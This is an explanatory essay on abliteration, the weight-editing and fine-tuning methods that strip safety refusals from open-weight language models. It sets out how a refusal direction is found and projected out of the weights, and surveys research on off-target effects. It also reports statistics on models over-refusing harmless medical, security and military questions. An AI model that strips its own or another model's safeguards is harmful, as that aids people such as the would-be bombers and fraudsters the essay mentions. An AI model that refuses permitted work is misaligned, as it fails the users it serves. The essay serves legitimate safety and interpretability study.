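# Can refusal be cleanly removed from an aligned language model? Weight editing and fine-tuning without refusals

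## What is refusal in a language model, and what would removing it cleanly mean?

A large language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, appending it and repeating the process. A refusal is a reply that declines a request rather than answering it well or badly. Developers produce this behavior through training, not by writing rules into the program. People who study or alter these models disagree about whether anyone can remove it afterwards without changing anything else.

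### How a model comes to refuse

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and the developer repeatedly adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more likely. The resulting model can reproduce much of the information in that text, but it doesn't reliably respond as an assistant would. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in documents.

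Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The developer first trains the model to imitate the replies in example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the second step, preference training, people or another model compare or score the model's replies, and training makes the better ones more probable. A common reason for the second step, given in IBM's *What is LLM alignment?*, is that imitating ideal examples is neither very exhaustive nor very flexible. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse some requests, and it can use both methods. Some example conversations pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal, and some comparisons rank a refusal above a helpful answer.

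Training produces the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that stay fixed while the model runs. There are often many billions of them. The numbers the model computes as it runs, called activations, depend on the prompt. Nearly all current models are transformers, which have a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, the model keeps a vector of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. If an early layer computes something like "this request is dangerous" and a later layer acts on it, the information has to travel through the residual stream, so researchers who want to find refusal inside a model tend to look there first.

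A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and users only send it text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. The two broad ways to alter it are fine-tuning and weight editing. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on example conversations. Weight editing changes the parameters by a computed formula or a narrow optimisation, with no example conversations to imitate. Abliteration is the common name for weight editing meant to remove refusal.

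Weight editing and fine-tuning both change the model's weights, but they differ in how the change is found. In weight editing, someone starts from a guess about what refusal looks like inside the model and computes a change that should cancel it. Fine-tuning requires no such guess, because someone supplies example conversations and the training procedure finds a change that makes them more likely. According to the forum post *What does abliteration actually cost*, hobbyists have been sharing models fine-tuned on data without refusals since at least 2023, and weight editing followed in 2024.

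### Who wants fewer refusals

The most common complaint is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Many routine hospital questions sound alarming, and *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical language models, uses such questions to check for over-refusal. They include how to manage suicidal ideation, when to use opioids in palliative care, and which drugs kill cancer cells.

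Refusal rates vary widely between models. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals of open-ended medical questions in nine languages and found almost none: 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on eight benchmarks and found refusals on six. The rates on those six ranged from 8.0% to 99.4%, with the highest on a set of rare-disease cases where GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused nothing. Difficulty does not explain the refusals, since on a set of medical licensing questions, the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 that Fable 5 missed.

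But many of those refusals probably did not come from the model's weights. On the rare-disease cases, every refusal came back as empty text with a refusal code, which suggests that something blocked the request before the model wrote anything. On another benchmark, 39 of 305 refusals contained substantial clinical reasoning that the service blocked anyway. Editing the weights would not change a filter that runs outside the model.

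In computer security, defenders and attackers use the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students had made while defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague, generic help as refusal. The rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack and zero for reading logs. The models refused requests with words like "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without them. They also refused more often when a request mentioned having permission (21.8%) than when it did not (11.6%).

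*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions, written by US Army veterans, that a model might consider unsafe. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, so they have an interest in the result. The highest refusal rate was 98.2%, and DeepSeek R1, which answered the most questions, answered 66.7%. The veterans were looking for questions likely to trigger refusals, so these rates don't represent everyday military use. The study also separates different ways of not answering. A model can refuse on grounds of safety or policy, deflect into generalities, or lack the knowledge, and sometimes the reply is blank, presumably because of a guardrail outside the model. The distinction matters here because a model that no longer refuses may still lack the knowledge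 to answer.

Safety researchers also have a reason to remove refusals, because a developer has to see what a published model does without them to know how dangerous it could become. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the gap between what a model's training makes it refuse and what it can do once its safeguards are removed. In its tests on Llama 3 models, the abilities that appeared were more dangerous in larger models.

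Some people object to refusal on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops abliteration software, complains in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* of a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable". NPR also describes people who used or sought altered models with the stated aim of carrying out a bombing or telephone fraud. All of these people can use the same altered file, and the original model's developer cannot see which of them is running it.

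### Three tests of a clean removal

People use "clean" in more than one sense. The forum post *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* uses it for an edit that carefully follows the published method rather than taking shortcuts. The dispute over whether refusal can be removed cleanly is instead about the result, which has to pass three tests.

A removal is complete if the model no longer refuses requests that were not used to make the change. An edit may work on the prompts used to compute it and fail on others. The usual measure is therefore residual refusal, the share of held-out harmful requests that the altered model still refuses. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, used 972 such requests and had a separate model judge the replies. He also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, as editing tools often do, and the result for a given model differed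 from the judge's by 7 percentage points on average. A claim that no refusals remain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests were tested and how refusals were counted.

Removing refusal is selective if nothing else about the model changes. No edit could meet that standard literally, so in practice the question is how large the off-target effects are, meaning changes in behaviour that follow from removing refusal but have nothing to do with it. If the model also stops refusing to discuss drugs that kill cancer cells, that is not an off-target effect, and many users want that change. Researchers compare exam scores before and after the edit, or measure how far the model's probabilities have moved, but neither method catches everything. Young found that a small shift in the probabilities for the first token of a reply, a common measure, did not guarantee a small loss of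 ability. Exams would also miss some changes entirely. A researcher who demonstrates abliterated models told NPR that some of them have a "bubbly persona" and call a plan for a bomb a great idea. This anecdote does not establish that the edit caused the cheerfulness, but a test of selectivity should be able to determine whether it did.

Finally, the removal is competent if the model gives good answers where it used to refuse. Compliance is easier to measure and is easily mistaken for competence. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. A poor answer after an edit can mean that the edit damaged the model or that the model never had the knowledge. The ideal comparison would be with a model that had the same training without the refusals, but for most published models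 none exists.

Any one test is easy to pass alone. A model that produces gibberish refuses nothing, and an untouched model is perfectly selective.

### The argument that it cannot be done

The case against clean removal, in its general form, goes like this:

1. Modern safety training spreads refusal through the model, so that no single part holds it.
2. The parts that carry refusal also carry other behaviour.
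3. So anyone who deletes refusal either leaves some of it behind or damages something else.
4. So the only course left is to train a new habit over the old one.

Step 4 describes teaching around refusal by fine-tuning the model on data that contains answers and no refusals. This method doesn't deliberately delete anything. The idea is that the model learns to answer while its old refusal behavior remains in place, unused.

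Premise 1 has some support from the developer of a newer, optimisation-based editing method, who reports, in a passage Young quotes, that refusal is easy to remove from older models but that the traditional edit is "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. Spreading would explain this, but Young lists other explanations that don't require it. A change of architecture can make a given edit less effective, later layers can partly compensate for the edit, and the prompts an editor uses to locate refusal can contaminate the estimate.

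Refusal that is spread across several features is not necessarily hard to remove. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson, Sohler and colleagues (2026) argue that existing models encode refusal this way, yet it can still collapse when an attacker suppresses the dominant feature. The attacks used prompts rather than weight edits, so the result applies to weight editing only by analogy. Still, it shows that for premise 1 to support the argument, refusal must have many parts and the remaining ones must keep producing refusals after one fails.

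Premise 2 seems to me to be carrying more of the load, and it is the one to press on.

A thorough enough edit could remove all of refusal even if it were spread through the model, provided it were separate from everything else. If refusal shared its location with other behaviour, removing all of it would affect that behaviour too, even if it were all in one place. The evidence on whether it is separate conflicts. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for a region of weights or activations that belongs to safety alone and found none. The regions with a strong effect on safety amplified usefulness and harmfulness together. Young, however, cites earlier work that traced safety to about 3% of a model's parameters, separable from the ones that make it useful. The 2025 result also concerns only linear separation, so a better method might separate what a linear one cannot.

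Step 3 follows only if "damages" can mean any damage, however slight. A loss of half a point on an exam would count, and hardly anyone who wants an altered model would care about that. The important question is how much ability the model loses for each refusal an edit removes, which has to be measured rather than deduced.

The word "only" in step 4 is also too strong. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that eliminating refusals entirely, without losing performance, requires a complete post-training run without safety data. This is neither deletion nor teaching around, since the model never learns to refuse, but it requires a model from before safety training and the means to redo all the later training. For someone who has only the finished model, fine-tuning may be the only option left, but that doesn't make it clean. Fine-tuning changes the same weights, so if those weights carry both refusal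 and other behaviour, premise 2 is a problem for fine-tuning too.

Not all fine-tuning removes refusal. EdgeRunner tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b for military tasks, and the resulting 20-billion-parameter model refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original.

The opposing view, the surgical claim, is that refusal depends on something small and separable, so an editor can remove it and leave the rest of the model intact. Its main support is a 2024 finding that in many chat models a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal. The edited model should also pass the test of competence if safety training only steers a model away from knowledge it still has, because good answers should reappear once the steering stops. Young cites work on one form of preference training that fits this, in which the model kept the unwanted ability and learned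 to bypass it.

The "cannot" position needs more proof than the surgical one because it covers every modern model and every method. One removal that passes all three tests on a modern model would refute it, while a hundred failed edits might show only that the methods were poor. The surgical claim can hold for some models but not others. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that whether removal had become harder depended on the pair, the method and the effort allowed.

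## Why did refusal look like something that could be subtracted?

The claim that refusal can be cleanly removed grew out of a failed search for a more complicated mechanism. In the winter of 2023–24, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to find the circuit behind refusal, meaning the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) and other parts that together make a model decline a dangerous request. They traced a rough outline of the circuit but learned little from it. They then looked for a feature of the residual stream that every harmful request might produce and that would make the model refuse. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a forum post of 27 April, reported finding one. A fuller paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), followed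 in June and appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

The researchers later saw a likely reason for the first failure. Other work had suggested that fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights very little and mostly shifts its activations slightly toward regions that already exist. Since a model learns to refuse during fine-tuning, refusal might also be a small shift with no mechanism of its own, and it is easy to imagine subtracting such a shift.

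### The difference between two averages

The activation for a given prompt reflects many things at once, such as its topic, language and phrasing. Averaging over many prompts washes most of that out. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations for a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and took the difference:

r = (average of h over harmful instructions) − (average of h over harmless instructions)

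Here h is an activation in the residual stream, and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product h·r (the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries) is a single number that measures how far h points in the refusal direction.

The subtraction keeps any average difference between the two sets, even one unrelated to refusal. Young cites one attempt to compare harmful requests with harmless ones on matching topics. That attempt produced no working refusal direction, so the usual comparison may partly pick up differences in topic.

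Whether a request is harmful is also a separate question from whether the model refuses it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, while Arditi and colleagues sorted theirs by whether they were harmful. Both methods produce much the same two groups when a chat model refuses nearly everything harmful, so comparing the groups' averages can't distinguish a representation of danger from a decision to decline. Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" for convenience and acknowledge that the direction may represent harm or danger, or something nobody could interpret.

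### Two causal tests

A difference in averages is only a correlation, and such correlations are common inside a language model. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head in a Llama 2 chat model. For more than half of the heads, the classifier could tell harmful instructions from harmless ones over 95% of the time. Yet disabling the heads with the best scores was a comparatively poor way to stop the model from refusing. Information about harm was widespread in the model, but most of the heads that carried it were not responsible for refusals.

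Arditi and colleagues therefore intervened on the model while it ran. In the first test, they removed the component along r from everything the model wrote to the residual stream, then gave it 100 harmful instructions from a public benchmark. Refusals dropped sharply, and a separate model classed many more of the replies as unsafe. A reader of the forum post estimated that 2% to 7% of refusals remained.

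In the second test, they added the direction while the model handled 128 harmless instructions, and the model began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, declined to list five books about machine learning, saying it would be unethical. When asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification was harmful and education is not a game.

The two tests together are stronger evidence than either alone. Removing the direction could have suppressed refusals merely by damaging the model, but damage would not explain why adding the direction made the model refuse to recommend books. The researchers had also chosen the direction only for how well removing it suppressed refusals, so they had not selected for its ability to cause refusals when added.

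The pattern held in 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated both tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and added a control. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests, but removing a random direction of matched size did not, which makes general disruption to the model an unlikely explanation. By late 2026 the method had become routine. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, which studies why models answer dangerous questions when they have to reply with a single letter, extracts the direction from two newer models with 8 billion parameters each and runs the two interventions as sanity checks.

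### The geometry of removal

To remove a direction, Arditi and colleagues used projection. If r has length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The dot product measures how much of h lies along r, and the formula subtracts that much. A flat map removes altitude in the same way, so two places that differ only in height appear at the same point, while positions north and east are unchanged. The residual stream of a small model may have 4,096 dimensions, and the projection leaves 4,095 of them.

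A weight edit can make this permanent. If someone applies the same projection to the weights that write to the residual stream, no part of the model can add anything along r, so the stream, which is the sum of what those parts write, has no component along r either. The edited model produces the same outputs as the running intervention, but it is an ordinary file that needs no special code to run.

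Projection also has little effect on most harmless prompts. In the forum discussion, Arditi and colleagues explained that most harmless prompts have a reading near zero along r, while harmful prompts have a strongly positive one. For a harmless prompt, h·r is therefore close to zero, so h′ is close to h. Subtracting a fixed amount of r would instead push harmless prompts to the negative side. The researchers had tried this and could not suppress refusals consistently while keeping the text coherent.

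Andy Zou, who had worked on an earlier study of such directions, objected that the result was not new because his group had already released code that switched off refusal by reversing the sign of a direction. Arditi and colleagues replied that the code showed this for one prompt on one model. The near-zero reading is still the best reason to have expected the edit to be selective, but it is an average and does not hold everywhere. Young notes that the direction can also contain part of the average harmless activation, in which case projecting it out also removes part of the activation on ordinary prompts.

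Even where the average is zero, a particular useful feature can overlap with r, and a small example shows what happens to it. Take a residual stream with only two dimensions, a refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8), and a feature u = (1, 0) that the model uses for some worthwhile purpose. Their dot product is 0.6. Removing r from u gives

u′ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The reading along u has fallen from 1 to 0.64, and the vector's length from 1 to 0.8. The second coordinate has changed from 0 to −0.48, so any later layer that uses it for another purpose now receives a signal that wasn't there before.

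The edit leaves 1 − cos²θ of the reading along a feature direction u, where θ is the angle between u and the refusal direction r. The feature loses nothing at 90 degrees, 3% at 80 degrees, and a quarter at 60 degrees. The edit is therefore strictly selective only if r is at right angles to every useful feature direction.

Most features in a large model are very close to perpendicular to the refusal direction r. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with an average cos²θ of 1/4096, so the average loss is about 0.02%. There is no obvious reason why a feature for French grammar or matching brackets would point near r, so removing r should leave it almost unchanged. The features at risk are those related to refusal in meaning, such as danger, suspicion, disapproval or doubt, because we can't assume their directions are random relative to r.

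The formula also doesn't directly measure lost ability. A later layer that depends only on whether the reading along u exceeds 0.5 would behave the same at 0.64 as at 1, but a layer that depends on the reading's exact size would not.

An editor might try to protect u by tilting the removed direction away from it, and Young describes later methods that correct the direction for ability and style in roughly this way. In the example, the tilted direction would be (0, 1), and removing it leaves u untouched. But a full-strength refusal signal of (0.6, 0.8) then becomes (0.6, 0), which still has a reading of 0.36 along the original r, so over a third of the signal survives. Where r and u overlap, a linear edit has to trade completeness against selectivity. The size of the trade-off depends on the angle between them, which has to be measured for each model.

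### What the exams picked up

Comparing test scores from before and after the edit is an indirect way to look for overlap. Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on all 13 models and concluded that the edit had little effect on abilities other than refusal. Qwen 7B was an exception, scoring lower after the edit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems.

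All 13 edited models scored lower than the originals on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people to repeat popular falsehoods, many of them about conspiracies, superstitions or stereotypes. If each model had been equally likely to score higher or lower, all 13 would score lower by chance once in 8,192 tries. The models are not independent, since several come from the same developer, but chance is still a poor explanation.

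Overlap better explains the fall in TruthfulQA scores. Rejecting a conspiracy theory may rely on some of the same features as rejecting a dangerous request, and damage to those features would show up on TruthfulQA. The benchmark may also partly measure refusal itself, because a good answer to a loaded question often declines to accept its premise. The fall counts against the edit's selectivity if it is an off-target effect of shared features, but not if it reflects the loss of refusal behaviour that the edit was meant to remove. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, though later studies with broader tests have reported off-target effects on tasks unrelated to refusal.

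In the same paper, Arditi and colleagues also found the direction in base models, which are pretrained models that have not yet gone through chat training. In the forum discussion, they had tentatively suggested that a base model learns some feature for harmfulness from its training text and that safety training then connects refusal to that feature.

This complicates the idea that refusal can be subtracted. If the account is right, safety training did not create the direction, and removing it does more than undo safety training. It is closer to removing the model's ability to detect harm than to removing only its refusal. Another reader asked whether anyone had tried discussing harm or danger with a model that could no longer represent the direction, which would be a fair test. The anecdote about cheerful edited models is at least what one would expect if the model had lost that ability.

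### The three percent

Two months before the forum post, Wei and colleagues had studied refusal through a model's weights instead of its activations. They gave each weight two scores. The first estimated how much setting the weight to zero would change the model's refusals of harmful requests, and the second estimated how much it would change ordinary helpful replies. They then looked for weights that scored high on the first but not on the second.

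They also ran a version of the analysis on ranks. A large weight matrix equals a sum of many simple matrices, each with output along only one direction, and the number of matrices in the sum is the rank. A typical matrix in the smaller of the two models has rank 4,096. The researchers kept the components that mattered for refusal and were perpendicular to those that mattered for ordinary replies.

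In both searches, a small edit was enough. Removing less than 3% of the weights, or fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, took the model from refusing every harmful request in the test to answering most of them. After one of the rank edits, the model answered 71% of plainly worded harmful requests and kept its average accuracy of 0.58 on six language tasks. Results like these made it look as if safety training affected only a small part of the model, which someone could remove.

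The 3% includes only the weights that remained after setting aside those that ordinary replies needed, so it doesn't show that refusal depends on only 3% of the weights. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for refusal without first setting those aside, refusals disappeared, but accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing just the single most important rank for refusal lowered it to 0.38. Both models were doing about as well as blind guessing, which would score about 0.375 because three of the six tasks offer two possible answers and the other three offer four.

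So the weights that contribute most to refusal also contribute to producing sensible language at all, which fits premise 2 of the argument against clean removal. The 3% is what remains after subtracting these shared weights. Removing that 3% stopped most refusals even with the shared weights still in place, which supports the surgical claim.

How much the careful edits damaged the model is also open to interpretation. Wei and colleagues counted an edited model as useful if its accuracy stayed above 0.5. A fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove nearly two fifths of the model's accuracy above the guessing level of 0.375. The rank edit that kept accuracy at 0.58 left 29% of the plainly worded requests unanswered. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so an answer without those phrases counted as compliance even if it was useless.

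All of this comes from Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues chose them because few open-weight models at the time had strong safety training, and they warn that other models may behave differently.

Wei and colleagues also tried to use the finding as a defence. If refusal depends on certain weights, a developer might protect it by freezing those weights during fine-tuning, but this hardly helped. After their longest fine-tuning run on harmless examples, the model answered 94% of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 89% with two thirds of its weights frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the old mechanism. This suggestion, which came from the same experiments that made refusal look removable, is an early version of the idea of teaching around refusal.

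### If fine-tuning could already do it, what was new?

People already knew in April 2024 that fine-tuning could remove refusals. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this in their post and gave it as a reason why publishing a second method created no new risk.

One commenter used the same fact to criticize the research, arguing that someone who only wanted to remove refusals would probably just tune a fine-tuning set-up carefully. The commenter concluded that the new method did nothing useful that older ones could not, and so gave no reason to trust the theory of model internals behind it. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, replied that the aim had been to understand models. The team wanted to test a claim about a model's internals by seeing whether it was good enough to accomplish anything on a real task. He called a cheaper way of removing safeguards "a real result (albeit the opposite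 of useful)", but said he would want more benchmarking before insisting that the method was cheaper, and agreed that it was not a qualitative advance on fine-tuning.

Rohin Shah, another participant, argued that researchers who look for anything interpretable in a model will always find something, but it may be unrepresentative. Here the team had picked refusal because people already cared about it, and the method still worked. The commenter granted that this made the results slightly better.

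Nanda's reply is sound. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on a guess about where refusal is, so its success can't confirm one. The edit tests the prediction that cancelling one direction out of thousands would stop most refusals. This could easily have failed, because cancelling one direction would have done almost nothing if refusal were spread evenly across hundreds. The result for those 13 models therefore counts against premise 1, the claim that safety training spreads refusal through the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later complicated this picture by finding distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

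The same experiment provides much less evidence about premise 2. Both causal tests would give the same results if the model used the direction for other things as well as refusing. Only the exam scores provided evidence about those other uses, and they were good with one consistent exception.

Fine-tuning already existed, so the value of the new method depended partly on whether people would use it. In a later comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the project's supervisor recalled assuming that anyone who really wanted an altered model would fine-tune one, and admitted that this was wrong. By then, about 5,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, had "abliterated" in their names, and three of them had passed 100,000 downloads. The supervisor's explanation was that the edit was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and that other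 people had produced good software and tutorials for it. People could choose the edit for these reasons whether or not it was clean, so the downloads are not evidence that the edited models were undamaged.

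## Is refusal one direction or spread through the model?

The 2024 experiments were evidence against the claim that safety training spreads refusal through the model. But Arditi and colleagues had only tried directions computed by subtracting one average activation from another. Other directions might work too, and if a model has many of them, refusal might be spread out in it.

### Cones of directions

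Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found such directions by training them. They started from a random direction and adjusted it in small steps so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse. They used Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

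The trained directions suppressed refusals about as well as the averaged ones and did less damage. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which all 13 of the earlier edited models had scored lower, removing the averaged direction lowered seven models' scores by 5.6 points on average, while removing the trained direction lowered them by 3.1. So at least part of the earlier drop came from an imprecise choice of direction, and an editor could avoid that part while still removing refusals.

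The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take N directions b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, and mix them in any proportions that aren't negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

The mixtures fill a cone, which is a wedge when there are two directions and is shaped like the corner of a room when there are three. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the edges so that every direction inside the cone would control refusal, then checked 256 directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As a cone's dimension rose, its weakest directions controlled refusal less well, and this decline began at lower dimensions in the smaller Qwen models. In the smallest Gemma model, going beyond four dimensions brought no further benefit.

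### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Five mutually perpendicular directions seem to be five separate mechanisms. The projection formula seems to support this, since removing a direction v doesn't change the component along a perpendicular direction r.

But this only holds at the point of the edit. The next layer computes a non-linear function of the altered vector and adds the result back, which may contain more or less of r than it would have without the edit. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one and tracked both through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

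The researchers therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one does not change how strongly the other is present in the activations at any layer. The search still found several such directions. Each suppressed refusals clearly better than a random direction did, though those found later worked less well. In the smallest Gemma model, removing several at once suppressed more refusals than removing one. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

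A single mechanism could produce all of these results, though that reading of them is reasonable. For example, a model with a two-dimensional residual stream might refuse whenever its two coordinates add up to more than 4. If a harmful request gives the activation (3, 3), the sum is 6 and the model refuses. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), and removing (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). Either way, the sum falls to 3 and the model answers. Removing any direction between those two also works, and the diagonal works best because removing it brings the sum to 0. Adding five units along any of these directions to a harmless request's activation of (0, 0) makes the model refuse.

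This imaginary model has a two-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges. Removing one edge doesn't change the reading along the other, and removing both lowers the total further than removing either one alone. Yet the model decides whether to refuse by a single sum, and removing one direction is enough to stop it refusing. Young, reviewing this work, makes the general point that a representation with many dimensions does not establish that an editor has to remove many directions.

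In the cones, removing any one direction suppresses refusals, at least until the cone gets too wide. This suggests that the directions work together to produce refusals, rather than acting as backups for one another. If refusal had five mechanisms that could each produce a refusal alone, the model would keep refusing after one was removed. The best evidence for backup mechanisms is the extra effect of removing several independent directions together, which the researchers report for a model with 2 billion parameters.

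### Recognising harm and declining to help

Refusal might also consist of separate steps, such as recognising danger and deciding to decline. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated these two steps by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, all of which are small and now old.

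They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow a request and open the model's turn. At the end of the request, the mistakes mostly grouped by harm, so harmful requests that the model would go on to answer looked like the harmful ones it would refuse. At the end of the template, they grouped by outcome, so those same requests looked like harmless ones. The models seem to encode harm first and refusal a few tokens later. Consistent with this, all three models refused less often when the closing markers were missing.

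Each place yields its own direction, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity averaged only about 0.1 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). But adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction caused refusals up to 94% of the time and adding the refusal direction up to 100%, so we can't tell from refusal rates alone that the directions mean different things.

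The researchers therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have different effects. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the answer should change to "Certainly" if adding a direction makes the model represent the request as harmful, but stay "No" if it only makes the model more likely to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction did push the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

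These results weaken the worry that removing the refusal direction also removes the model's ability to detect harm, which arose because the direction was found in base models. A direction taken from the end of the template seems to carry mostly the decision to decline. Zhao and colleagues also trained the models on up to 400 answers to harmful requests. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but the harmfulness reading at the end of the request hardly changed.

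They also found that the harmfulness direction differed between categories of risk, while the refusal directions for those categories were similar. The model seems to recognize different kinds of harm in different ways but refuse them through a shared step. If so, a small edit to that step would remove refusal across categories, even though the processing before it is varied.

### Different reasons for refusing

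Models also refuse for reasons other than danger, such as when a request is incomplete, is beyond their abilities, or assumes they are a person with a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

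Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as human produced remarks about not being human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. There were exceptions, such as the direction from incomplete requests, which did not increase refusals in Qwen 7B.

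Removal was less uniform. In Gemma 2, no direction computed from a single kind of refusal turned more than 14.1% of refusals into answers on a combined test, but one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1%. The mixed direction turned 69.5% in Llama 3 8B and 87.1% in Qwen. The researchers also report that removing the safety direction made refusals of harmful content collapse, which seems hard to reconcile with that direction's poor results on the combined test, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The contrast between narrow and mixed directions still matters, because an edit can fail when its direction comes from too narrow a sample, and someone who sees it fail might wrongly conclude that refusal has too many dimensions to remove. It is unclear whether removing the 13% to 31% of refusals that survived the mixed direction would require more than one direction.

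To find out why such different directions act alike, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. A small core of features recurred across the 11 kinds of refusal, while a larger number were specific to particular topics or styles. Each direction was a different mixture of features, including some from the core. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety and reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a shared commitment to decline, with details that then vary by reason.

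In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured how many dimensions an intervention needs in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They added or removed sets of one, two, three and five directions and counted a success only if the reply was still coherent. They defined a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the number of directions beyond which control stops improving. For refusals that come from safety training, that number was one. A single direction could both cause and suppress them, and further directions added little. Several different directions worked about equally well, as expected from the cones.

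The same researchers then studied models under an instruction to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing even five directions did not stop these refusals in Llama, and it spoiled the text in Qwen. Removing the directions for safety refusals barely affected these refusals either.

This second result is only a limited problem for the surgical claim. A model that declines everything on request is following an instruction, and someone who wants fewer safety refusals has no reason to remove that ability. An edit that stops safety refusals but preserves this ability is more selective than one that removes both. However, Wang and colleagues tested only two small models, with 50 prompts per setting. Young also cites a study of Llama 3 8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller perpendicular directions, such as one for role-play, adjusted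 it. Calling refusal "one-dimensional" may therefore only be a good approximation.

### Spread through the weights, narrow in the activations

All of this concerns activations rather than the weights someone would edit to remove refusal. Training can spread a behaviour across many weights even if the behaviour's effect on the residual stream is a simple shift.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied offensive language in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards and had never learned to refuse. They found vectors among its weights that made insults and swear words more likely. Each vector was active only when the residual stream pointed in a certain direction. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of preference training, to make such language less likely. On 1,199 provocative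 prompts, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

The offensive vectors remained after training, and cosine similarities between the weights before and after training were above 0.99 throughout the model. Many tiny changes in different layers had added up to an offset in the residual stream that steered the activations away from the regions that trigger those vectors. The model had learned to bypass the behaviour but kept the means to produce it, and the researchers could bring it back.

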